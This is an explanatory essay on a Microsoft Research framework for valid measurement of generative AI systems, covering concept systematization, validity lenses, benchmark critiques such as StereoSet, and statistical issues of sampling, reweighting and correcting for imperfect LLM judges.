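# Microsoft Research's proposed shared standard for measuring generative AI systems

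## What the paper proposes and why

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request. People who build or regulate these systems evaluate them to learn what they can do and what harm they may cause. An evaluation usually produces a number, such as the share of exam questions a system answered correctly or the share of its responses that contained a stereotype. In December 2024, fourteen researchers at Microsoft Research proposed a common way to arrive at such numbers and explain what they mean. Their paper, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024), extends a framework that two political scientists built for measuring things like democracy. Under the extended framework, an evaluator defines the property of interest, the individual cases that receive a score, the larger set of cases that the result should describe,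 and the quantity to report.

The "standard" in the title is a shared vocabulary and a set of questions to answer. It contains no pass marks and no procedure for certifying a system.

### A short workshop paper

Chouldechova and colleagues posted the four-page paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 2 December 2024. Twelve days later it was included in a poster session at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The session was part of a workshop called *Statistical Frontiers in LLMs and Foundation Models*, which covered statistical methods for large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and other large general-purpose models. The bar for entry was modest, so acceptance is little evidence that the framework works. NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2024) welcomed early-stage work of any length, promised no published proceedings, and said reviewers would ask whether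 attendees would find a submission interesting.

The paper offers little evidence on that point either. Its argument is brief, and it reports no experiment. The authors write that they refined the framework on many examples, including face verification and speech recognition, but the paper applies every part of it to only one example, a hypothetical search engine called ChatSearch, and does so only in outline.

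Most of the authors have worked in the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists at Microsoft Research in New York. Hanna Wallach, the paper's last author, founded it in 2022. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC* page, the team particularly emphasizes measuring the properties of AI systems and applies its research through partnerships inside Microsoft and across the industry. In December 2025, a year after the paper came out, Microsoft Research listed eleven of the fourteen authors as STAC members and two, lead author Alexandra Chouldechova and Solon Barocas, as collaborators. It did not list A. Feder Cooper. By February 2026 it no longer listed Chouldechova or Emily Corvi, who had been a member. Chouldechova is a statistician who taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2024, according to her Microsoft Research profile, *Alex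 Chouldechova*. Much of what the paper adds to the older framework comes from statistics.

### The complaint about current evaluations

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people evaluate generative AI in ad hoc ways, which makes results hard to interpret or compare. They spend very few words on this. Their closing paragraph refers to current "disparate-seeming and ad hoc practices" and cites two outside works, Stanford's *AI Index* report for 2024 and a New York Times article by Kevin Roose. The abstract on the workshop's website, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems*, made the same complaint in its second sentence. Neither text supports the complaint with a survey of existing evaluations or an example of two results that somebody wrongly compared.

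The authors write "disparate-seeming" because they think that many evaluations that look unrelated are tasks of the same kind, and that a common description would show this.

A longer paper from February 2025, by the same fourteen people and six others, explains more fully why to expect trouble. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of generative AI have to measure abstract properties more often than evaluators of older machine-learning systems did. An evaluator can't observe a system's "mathematical reasoning" directly and has to infer it from something observable, such as written answers. People may also disagree about what the property is. Social scientists have dealt with both difficulties for more than fifty years when measuring properties like ideology and media bias, which is why the Microsoft authors drew on political science.

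### The framework from political science

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, made a similar complaint about their own field, political science. They wrote that political scientists constantly relied on the validity of their measurements but paid surprisingly little attention to the subject. They knew of no major statement on it since 1989, and they counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They also wanted to reconcile researchers who score countries numerically with those who classify them through qualitative study, as each group was sceptical of the other's tools. Their subtitle therefore offers "a shared standard" for both, a phrase the Microsoft title echoes.

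Adcock and Collier define validity as whether scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept that a researcher set out to measure. A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same results. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a judge (the person or model that labels each response) marks every mention of a nationality as a stereotype, its labels may be identical each time but will still overcount stereotypes. Methodologists disagree about whether scores can be valid without being reliable. Some say that scores with a lot of random error can still be valid if they are right on average, while others say that valid scores must also be reliable. Adcock and Collier take no side, but they focus on systematic error, which repeating the measurement does not reveal.

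Their framework has four levels, and democracy is their running example. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to the word, from free elections to economic equality. From this range a researcher forms a *systematized concept*, which is an explicit definition. Joseph Schumpeter's procedural definition, for example, leaves out the policy outcomes that had been central to what he called the classical theory of democracy. The third level, *indicators*, includes any systematic way of scoring or classifying cases. Applying the indicators to actual countries produces *scores*.

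Researchers also move back up the levels when an odd score exposes a gap in a definition. Procedural definitions of democracy could give high scores to Central and South American countries where the military kept whole areas of policy out of the elected government's control. Many scholars thought it wrong to call those countries democratic, and some amended the definition to require that an elected government have real power to rule.

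Separating the levels is useful mainly in arguments. Suppose an index scores Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency, and a critic objects. If the critic means that the index poorly captures the definition its makers adopted, the dispute is about measurement, and evidence about the index can help to settle it. But the critic might mean that the definition leaves out something essential to democracy. That dispute is about the concept, and work on the index will not resolve it. Adcock and Collier reserve the word "validity" for the dispute about measurement. They think conceptual disputes matter but want them conducted separately, because anyone who tries to validate a score against a word with several competing meanings may get a different answer for each meaning.

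The Microsoft authors keep the separation but use "validity" more broadly. Chouldechova and colleagues locate validity concerns in slippage between any of the levels, including the step from the background concept to the definition. Wallach and colleagues explicitly recommend testing validity in conceptual debates as well as operational ones. This is a real departure from the 2001 article, though neither paper presents it as one. A "validity problem" in the Microsoft papers may therefore be a problem with the definition itself.

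### The measurement task

To apply these ideas to AI, Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a sentence that has four blanks: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. They call any request of this form a measurement task and give two examples.

In one example, an evaluator wants to assess the mathematical reasoning of a tutoring system built on a language model, and measures its average performance on questions from the mathematics section of the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam. The amount is the average, the concept is performance, each question is an instance, and the exam is the population.

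The other concerns a conversational search system and the risk that it stereotypes people. The amount is prevalence, meaning the proportion of cases that show the concept. The concept is stereotyping, the instances are the system's outputs, and the population is its current deployment in the United States. The result would therefore not apply to the same system in India, or necessarily in the United States after an update.

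The same one-sentence template can describe both an exam average and a rate of harmful output, even though they look like different kinds of result. This is what the authors mean by putting evaluations "on a common footing". The practical benefit is clearest when results conflict. If two teams report different rates of stereotyping for the same product, the template gives them a short list of possible causes to check. The teams may have defined stereotyping differently or had users from different countries. One may have scored single responses and the other whole conversations, or one may have reported how often stereotyping occurs and the other how severe it is on average.

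A measurement can fill every slot in the template and still be poor, but the template makes its gaps visible. In the tutoring example, the evaluator cares about mathematical reasoning, but the concept slot holds only "performance", so someone still has to argue that performance reflects reasoning. The population consists of exam questions, which may not resemble what students bring to a tutor.

### The grid

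Each blank begins as a loose phrase, and the framework takes all four elements through the same three processes. *Systematization* turns the phrase into an explicit definition, *operationalization* turns the definition into a working procedure, and *application* runs the procedure on actual cases. The table below shows the results for the search system. The terms in italics are the paper's own, and the other entries are illustrations.

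| Element | Systematization | Operationalization | Application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | *Systematized concept*: an explicit definition of stereotyping | *Annotation procedures*: instructions for labelling a response | Labels on actual responses |
| Instance | A decision on what one case includes: the response alone, or the response with the user's query | A method for extracting such cases from the system's records | The extracted cases |
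| Population | A statement of whose use, where and when, the result should describe | *Sampling design*: the rule for drawing cases | The sample drawn |
| Amount | *Target parameter*: the exact quantity wanted, such as the share of all responses in the population that stereotype | *Estimator*: the rule for calculating that share from the sample | The estimate |

The entries depend on one another. Whether a response counts as stereotyping may depend on whether the judge also sees the query that prompted it, so a decision about instances can change the labels. The authors therefore let evaluators revise earlier choices in light of later findings, as Adcock and Collier did. Evaluators can also change one element to fix a problem with another. If the estimates vary too much to be useful, for example, evaluators may change the sampling design or clarify the annotation procedures.

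The paper's terms are not entirely consistent. In the abstract, evaluators must systematize, operationalize and apply "contexts" and "metrics" as well as concepts, whereas the body refers to populations, instances and amounts. "Metric" corresponds to amount, since the body describes choosing a metric as defining a target parameter and then estimating it. "Context" presumably covers both population and instance, though the authors never say so. The body's terms are better because using one word for both population and instance would hide the difference between which cases the result is about and what counts as one case.

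Only the concept row, which separates defining a thing from scoring it, comes from Adcock and Collier. The Microsoft authors changed some of the vocabulary, replacing conceptualization, indicators and scoring cases with systematization, annotation procedures and application. Their own contribution is to call for the same treatment of instances, populations and amounts, which they say deserve equal attention.

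The 2001 article partly addressed these matters. Adcock and Collier mention inference from samples to populations, but as a related task outside measurement validity. They also discuss at length how a measure that works in one setting can fail in another. They describe a five-country study of political participation in which the researchers counted party membership in four countries but used campaign activity in the United States, where party membership means something different. They treat context as a threat to the scoring of a concept, not as a separate item for the researcher to define and sample from.

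Wallach and colleagues explain that the framework traditionally left out populations and sampling because many social scientists measure a concept in a data set that somebody has already specified. A scholar who scores every country in South America, for example, has no sampling to do. Evaluators of generative AI are less likely to start with a fixed set of cases. They often have to decide which responses to collect, and from what kind of use, and those decisions help determine what the final number means. Statisticians already had tools for this, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not claim to have invented target parameters or sampling designs. Their new arrangement requires evaluators to answer the statistician's questions alongside the political scientist's.

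## Defining a concept before choosing how to score it

Wallach and colleagues work through the whole process for one concept in their longer paper, published in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference. In their example, an evaluator wants to know how much of a system's text demeans social groups. They report no scores, so the example illustrates the steps without testing them.

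### From a broad idea to a number

The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demean". The evaluator first chooses which groups to cover, in this case women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. This choice excludes other groups, so a system could insult a religious minority in every answer and still score zero.

Wallach and colleagues then borrow a definition from Su Lin Blodgett's doctoral thesis. It covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. The definition doesn't specify what a threat to dignity looks like in writing, so two careful readers could still disagree about whether a joke meets it.

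The evaluator searches the research literature for language patterns that a reader can identify. The example has five: equating a group with an animal, calling for animal-like treatment of it, equating it with an object, giving it object-like qualities, and equating it with a disease or disorder. A list like this is easier to apply consistently, but it can leave things out. Wallach and colleagues imagine critics pointing out that this one omits common slurs and calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

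The patterns come from work later published by Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory is the study of what people do by saying something. Corvi and colleagues use it to separate demeaning a group from stereotyping it. Both present the group as different, but a stereotype also treats some trait as a sign of genuinely belonging to it, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". The distinction is hard to apply. Corvi and colleagues list "inspirational" praise under stereotyping, while the imagined critic in the ICML paper wants it counted as demeaning. All twelve researchers behind the taxonomy also co-wrote the ICML paper. An evaluator has to decide which category such praise belongs in, or it may be counted in both or neither.

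Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable equal to the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. (Adcock and Collier used the word more broadly, to cover scoring procedures as well.) The score for output i is s<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>, where x<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times pattern j occurs in that output, and the total for a set of outputs is the sum of their scores. Simple addition ignores severity, so an output that likens older people to worn-out furniture three times scores 3, while one that calls once for treating disabled people like animals scores 1.

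After systematizing the concept, the evaluator begins operationalizing it by choosing who will read the outputs. Sociolinguists are trained to spot language patterns, members of the chosen groups know what it is like to be targeted by them, and crowdworkers (people paid small sums for online tasks) are probably cheapest but may need more training. The evaluator also writes annotation guidelines that define every pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilots to find ambiguities. Without counterexamples, annotators might wrongly count a response that quotes an insult to condemn it.

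Evaluators can also lose part of a concept's meaning when they combine scores. If three annotators count 0, 0 and 2 demeaning remarks in a response about disability, and only the third is disabled, the median is 0 and the disabled annotator's count has no effect on the result. A programming error can cause a similar loss, for instance by dropping one indicator from the sum.

The evaluator can then apply the procedure to a set of outputs, or revise the definition if the procedure proves too costly or impractical.

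### Why keep the definition separate

As with Mexico's democracy score, a written definition shows what kind of dispute people are having. Suppose the system gets a low score and a disability campaigner objects, pointing to a response that praises a wheelchair user as "inspirational". Retraining the annotators will not help if the list of patterns leaves out such remarks. If the list includes them, either the guidelines or the annotators failed.

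The campaigner can also read the list without knowing how a classifier works. Wallach and colleagues expect a separate definition to let users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities join debates that engineers would otherwise settle in code.

There is some evidence that this can work. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed what makes a picture of an object from their own culture appropriate, and the researchers turned their comments into yes/no criteria. Blind participants, for example, did not want a guide cane to look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write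 criteria for a braille notetaker, its criteria required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

The study is less helpful on how to handle disagreement, because the researchers dropped criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was acceptable. The researchers also wrote the final rubrics themselves. In related work, *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026), community members checked and refined a definition of erasure, the failure to acknowledge that a group exists.

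### Seven lenses of validity

An evaluator can't validate a count of demeaning remarks against a correct count, because there isn't one that everyone agrees on. Wallach and colleagues instead recommend gathering several kinds of evidence, which they call lenses.

| Lens | What is in question | Test for the demeaning-text example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Whether the definition, procedure and scores look reasonable | Show them to a colleague, who may notice the missing slurs |
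| Content | Whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and whether the procedure follows the definition | Ask members of the chosen groups to review the patterns, and outsiders to audit the scoring |
| Convergent | Whether the scores resemble those from a validated measure of the same or a similar concept | Compare the counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns |
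| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from measures of other concepts | Compare the counts with scores for hostile or negative text on the same outputs |
| Predictive | Whether the scores predict something outside the definition but related to it | Use the counts to predict which user inputs mentioned the chosen groups |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores confirm something already known about the concept | Check whether the counts confirm that demeaning text often causes user complaints |
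| Consequential | What measuring does to people | Look for distressed annotators, or for filters that block group members from getting help to write about their own lives |

Some of these tests can help locate a fault. If human annotators and a classifier look for the same patterns but return different counts, something is wrong with the scoring. If they work from different definitions, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the scoring or both.

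None of the lenses has a passing threshold, and Wallach and colleagues admit there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. They want stronger evidence when the stakes are high and a new check whenever someone uses a measure in a new setting.

### Benchmarks that skipped the definition

Chouldechova and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that evaluators go straight from a vague concept to instructions for crowdworkers. Wallach and colleagues give two older examples, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. They consist largely of paired sentences, one meant to express a stereotype and the other to counter it or express it less. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, and 50% is supposed to be ideal. The crowdworkers who supplied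 the material had only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to rely on their own ideas. They might disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalization counts as one.

Failing to define a concept first can lead to faulty test items. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined random samples of 100 tests from each benchmark. They judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample free of the faults they were looking for, and 6% and 0% for StereoSet's two types of test. Forgiving typos and similar slips raised the figures only to between 7% and 10%. Blodgett and colleagues devised the list of faults themselves, so another team might be more lenient, but many of the examples are hard to defend.

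The paper's title comes from a StereoSet test labelled as being about race. The test opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelled), then offers a choice between two sentences about an exchange student, who excels at art and drama in one and at football in the other. It is unclear what racial stereotype this could reveal. Blodgett and colleagues separate faults of definition from faults of scoring, and this test has both. It targets no historically disadvantaged group, which suggests that nobody had settled what should count as a stereotype. It also confuses nationality with race, so it would be a poor test of racial stereotypes under any definition.

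Maths benchmarks had a milder version of the problem. MATH, a 2021 collection of competition problems, was meant to measure problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath (2024) was meant to explore what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Scores on both served as evidence of "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues concede that such benchmarks usually involved light systematization, such as deciding whether to score final answers or individual steps. But they found no complete definition, and they cite a 2022 finding that some scores depended on how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the frequency of a number should have nothing to do with reasoning.

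### A review of 445 benchmark articles

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, offers much broader evidence of how common the problem is than a few bad examples can. It started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers then recorded how each article defined what it measured, which tasks and scoring rules it used, and how it supported its claims.

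Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, so it is too crude to say that benchmarks lack definitions. However, the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon had several possible definitions or no clear one. The 78.2% figure also doesn't show how many definitions specify observable indicators and how to combine them, as Wallach and colleagues want, so it doesn't refute their complaint.

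Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are less precise than the decimals suggest. One main reviewer coded each article, and when the team had 46 articles reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

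Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is to define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure any sub-components separately. The others cover confounding skills, unrepresentative items, reused data, test questions that leak into training data, statistics, error analysis, and the argument for validity. They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems from 2021, and conclude that it is generally a valid measure of performance on such problems. They are more doubtful about treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

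*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a later study by Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Wallach and Chouldechova (2026), looked for the effects of loose definitions in benchmark scores. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Among safety benchmarks the correlations were often weak, and for bias, refusal and safety detection they were frequently near or below zero. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Higher BBQ accuracy may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

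Desai and colleagues could not tell whether the weak correlations came from poor tests or from different but legitimate ideas of concepts such as bias, because benchmark makers had seldom specified their concepts well enough.

### "They kind of work"

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they say they have heard in conversation. One is that existing evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and everybody uses them. They reply that this isn't good enough now that people use AI systems in so many settings, and that researchers widely acknowledge the limitations of current tests. The reply is fairly weak because it mostly reports a growing consensus and gives no example of a bad benchmark leading to a bad decision. The BBQ result is better evidence because developers still rely on that test.

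Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) further support the critics in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, finding that some existing tools do not meaningfully measure what practitioners want to know. But they also found that practitioners leave useful tools unused because of practical and institutional problems, which a better definition would not fix.

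Other researchers agree that validity matters but want to borrow different methods from the social sciences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that validity will help only if evaluators apply formal statistical models from measurement theory to benchmark results. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for an older theory from psychology, in which a researcher predicts how a concept should relate to others and then checks whether the scores correlate as predicted. Wallach and colleagues include similar checks among their lenses but put the written definition first.

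The objection that the framework takes too much work is harder to dismiss. Wallach and colleagues say that people who already think about their assumptions should not find it "a heavy lift", and that nobody has to consult social scientists to use it, though doing so is probably wise for high-stakes work. They answer "Correct" to the complaint that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, but add that any other way of improving matters would too. Some of the same researchers are blunter in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which has Wallach as last author. They call systematization cognitively demanding and resource-intensive, and say these demands are part of the reason people skip it.

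### Asking AI to write the definition

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could do some of this work. They first designed a standard format, the *concept specification*, which breaks a concept into patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it. Its slots include "target group", with values such as religion, and "hate expression", with values such as slur or dehumanization. Each value is supposed to have a precise definition.

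They then compared two methods, both using OpenAI's o3 model. In the direct method, a single prompt gives the task, the format and the criteria for a good specification. The multi-agent method imitates a research team. One AI agent writes a literature report, others play a panel of experts who debate over several rounds, and a final pair drafts and criticizes the specification. The researchers tried both methods on hate-based rhetoric and on digital empathy, meaning empathy in an AI system's replies. For comparison, they took a definition of each concept from an existing paper and rewrote it in the same format. They call these rewritten definitions a lower bound, not a gold standard, because the original papers were not written with the format in mind.

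One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Both experts co-wrote the paper and could often recognize which method had produced which specification.

| Attribute | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: direct | Hate: reference | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: direct | Empathy: reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
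| Ease of operationalizing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Granularity | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to stakeholders | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The last three rows concern the records of how each specification came about, which the direct method does not produce.

All three specifications of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity, the lowest possible score, which means they had several unresolved cases of missing, vague or inconsistent definitions, or of definitions that non-experts would struggle to read. That is a serious failing if definitions are written down so that outsiders can contest them. The experts found that some definitions were circular (race and ethnicity was defined as references to groups by race and ethnicity) and others overlapped (non-binary people appeared under both gender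 and gender identity). The direct method did much better on empathy, scoring 4 for both clarity and ease of operationalizing, but one expert's review of one specification is too little evidence to rule out luck.

Agarwal and colleagues think the main advantage of the multi-agent method is the record it leaves. I would give this somewhat less weight, because the logs of the simulated debates ran to over a hundred pages each and the experts could not check them in detail.

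 That makes the trail less useful to anyone hoping to audit a definition quickly.

The researchers also measured how much one specification reveals about another, which they call *information recoverability*. A language model labelled the same set of texts twice, once under each specification. A statistical model then predicted the second set of labels from the first. For each label, the score is 1 − CE/H, where H is the uncertainty in the label without information from the other specification and CE is the prediction error that remains with it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than one based only on how common the label is.

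For hate-based rhetoric, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505. Predicting the direct specification's labels from the multi-agent one's scored highest, while the reverse scored 0.391, which suggests that the direct specification draws coarser distinctions. For empathy, predicting one AI-written specification's labels from the other's scored 0.277 in one direction and 0.317 in the other, while every comparison involving the reference scored between 0.124 and 0.172. Specifications of the same concept can therefore divide it up quite differently, and the metric doesn't measure which division is better. Some of the gap may also be labelling noise, because a second language model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's, especially on empathy.

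The objection about effort remains unresolved. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the hours needed with and without AI help, ask practitioners to try the methods, or test whether the specifications lead to better annotations.

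## Specifying the instances, the population and the amount

Even with a good definition of stereotyping, an evaluator has to decide which pieces of a system's output to score, how to choose them and what number to report. Chouldechova and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates these decisions with a hypothetical search engine, ChatSearch. Its product team knows that ChatSearch can stereotype people because red teamers (testers who try to provoke bad output) have made it do so. The team now wants to know how often this happens in ordinary use.

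### What counts as one case

The team can show the judge each response alone or with the query that prompted it. Suppose a user writes that her daughter loves physics and asks which careers would suit her, and ChatSearch suggests nursing and primary teaching. The response alone is unremarkable, but next to the query it looks like a stereotype about women. Conversely, a response that lists "bad at maths" and "too emotional to lead" looks sexist until the judge sees that the user wanted examples of sexist stereotypes for an essay. A judge who sees only responses will miss some stereotypes and wrongly flag other responses, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

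Some stereotyping shows up only when the judge compares responses to different people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, uses a pair of responses as the instance, one to a user with a female name and one to a user with a male name. A chatbot that ignores gender might talk about education half the time and engineering the other half. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and a judge who sees one such pair may reasonably call it a stereotype. But another quarter of pairs will show the reverse. The paper therefore subtracts the second rate from the first, so this chatbot scores zero.

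An instance could also be a whole conversation. If 0.3% of responses stereotype and these responses occur at random, about 3% of ten-response conversations will contain at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, since stereotyping responses are likely to cluster in conversations about certain topics.

### Whose use the number describes

Wallach and colleagues argue that the choice of population should depend on the reason for measuring. A team that wants to know whether a typical user is more likely to see demeaning text or stereotypes needs a sample of typical use. A team building filters may learn more from adversarial use. The danger is sampling one population and reporting the result as if it described the other.

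Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that 2% of typical queries concern social groups. ChatSearch stereotypes in 10% of its responses to those queries and in 0.1% of its responses to all others. The prevalence in typical use is then

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%,

or about three responses in a thousand. Now suppose that 80% of the queries in the red team's test set concern social groups. The same calculation gives

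0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0.1% = 8.02%,

which is 27 times as high. ChatSearch behaves identically in both cases, and the judge may have labelled every response correctly. The only difference is the mix of queries. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because red teamers also word their queries to cause trouble.

For a deployed system, the team can randomly sample responses from a particular period. Wallach and colleagues note that the sample represents typical use only if people use the system in much the same way at other times. A new system has no such records, and replaying queries from another product doesn't solve the problem, because what a user types next depends on the system's last answer. Wallach and colleagues suggest simulating users, but someone then has to show that the simulated users behave like real ones. An evaluator can also make a narrower claim. In *ASSERT* (2026),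 a measurement pipeline for audits, the population is the set of transcripts that the pipeline's own test design produces.

### The target and the estimate

ChatSearch's team also has to choose a target parameter. This could be the share of all responses in typical use that stereotype, or the share of users who see at least one such response in a month. The share of users could be much higher, and a team worried about how many people it offends might prefer to measure that. The simplest estimator of the share of responses is the share of sampled responses that the judge labels as stereotyping.

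The distinction between the target and the estimator also separates describing a sample from drawing conclusions about a population. Suppose the team draws 2,000 ChatSearch responses at random and finds six that stereotype. The count of six describes the sample and is correct however the team chose the responses. Inferring that about 0.3% of all ChatSearch responses stereotype goes beyond the sample to responses nobody has read, so whether the inference is justified depends on how the team drew the sample.

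Even with random sampling and perfect labels, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to the next, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for a true rate a and a sample of n responses. If a is 0.298% and n is 2,000, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from about 0.06% to 0.54%. If an update halved the rate of stereotyping, a second sample of the same size would probably not show the drop convincingly.

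The team could reuse the red team's test set and correct for its unusual mix of queries by multiplying the rate for each kind of query by that kind's share of typical use, then adding the results. This again gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%. Such *reweighting* gives the right answer only if the rate within each kind of query is the same in both samples. If the red team's queries about social groups are more provocative than ordinary ones, and 30% of the responses to them contain stereotypes, the reweighted figure is 0.698%, more than twice the true rate.

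The test set is also an inefficient sample, even when the rates do match. With 2,000 responses, 1,600 of them to queries about social groups, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for a simple random sample. The error is larger because a third of the stereotyping in typical use comes from the other 98% of queries, which only 400 responses cover. If the judge finds one stereotype among those 400 instead of none, the estimate rises from about 0.2% to about 0.45%.

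Reweighting is more trustworthy when the evaluator controls the selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so widely seen items count for more. A model scores each item for risk, and riskier and more-viewed items are more likely to be selected, though every viewed item has some chance. The estimator then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violating items was 6 to 11.4 times as high in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone.

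Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them. But it knows each item's probability of selection, which is an advantage over a red team's test set, where there is no way to know how likely a red teamer was to think of a particular query.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the labels have been perfect. In practice the judge, often another language model, will miss some stereotypes and flag some harmless responses. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of stereotyping responses that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags wrongly. If the true prevalence is a, then on average

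observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose ChatSearch's judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. It will label about 98% of responses correctly. But although the true prevalence of stereotyping is 0.298%, the judge will flag about 2.3% of responses (0.9 × 0.298% + 0.02 × 99.702%). Nearly nine in ten of the flagged responses will be false alarms, because harmless responses are so much more common than stereotyping ones.

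This problem mainly affects rare concepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch happens at a true rate of FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 17% for ChatSearch's judge. A harm that appears in a few responses per thousand is far below that, so the judge would overstate its rate.

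If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For ChatSearch this gives (0.02262 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), which is 0.298% again. But the team has to estimate the error rates, usually by comparing the judge's labels with human ones on a separate set of responses. If it estimates the FPR at 1.5% when it is actually 2%, the corrected prevalence is 0.86%, almost three times the true value. If it estimates the FPR at 2.5%, the corrected prevalence is −0.27%, which is impossible.

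Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the main sample and the estimated error rates, but it would be very wide in the ChatSearch example. If the judge labels 2,000 responses and the team estimates the FPR from 500 responses that humans have marked as harmless, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly three times the prevalence. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, the team would need about 17,000 human-checked harmless responses to match the precision of 2,000 perfect labels. It would do better to have humans label 2,000 random responses and not use the judge.

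That conclusion depends on the invented figures. Using an automated judge could be worthwhile if it had far fewer false positives or the concept were more common, and Lee and colleagues work out when it works better than human labels alone. Their method also treats human labels as the truth and assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a strong assumption for a concept like stereotyping.

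Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest regard the correction as optional. They prefer to report the uncorrected rate and monitor the labelling model's errors separately. This is reasonable for spotting trends while the error rates stay stable, but the uncorrected rate could still be far from the true one.

### When two results can be compared

People often want these numbers so they can compare them, for example to see whether one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines comparisons of success rates in adversarial tests, but its statistical argument also applies to other evaluations. According to the paper, a comparison is meaningful if the target parameters are comparable and each result is a valid measurement of its target. Parameters are comparable when a difference between them would support the claim someone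 wants to make.

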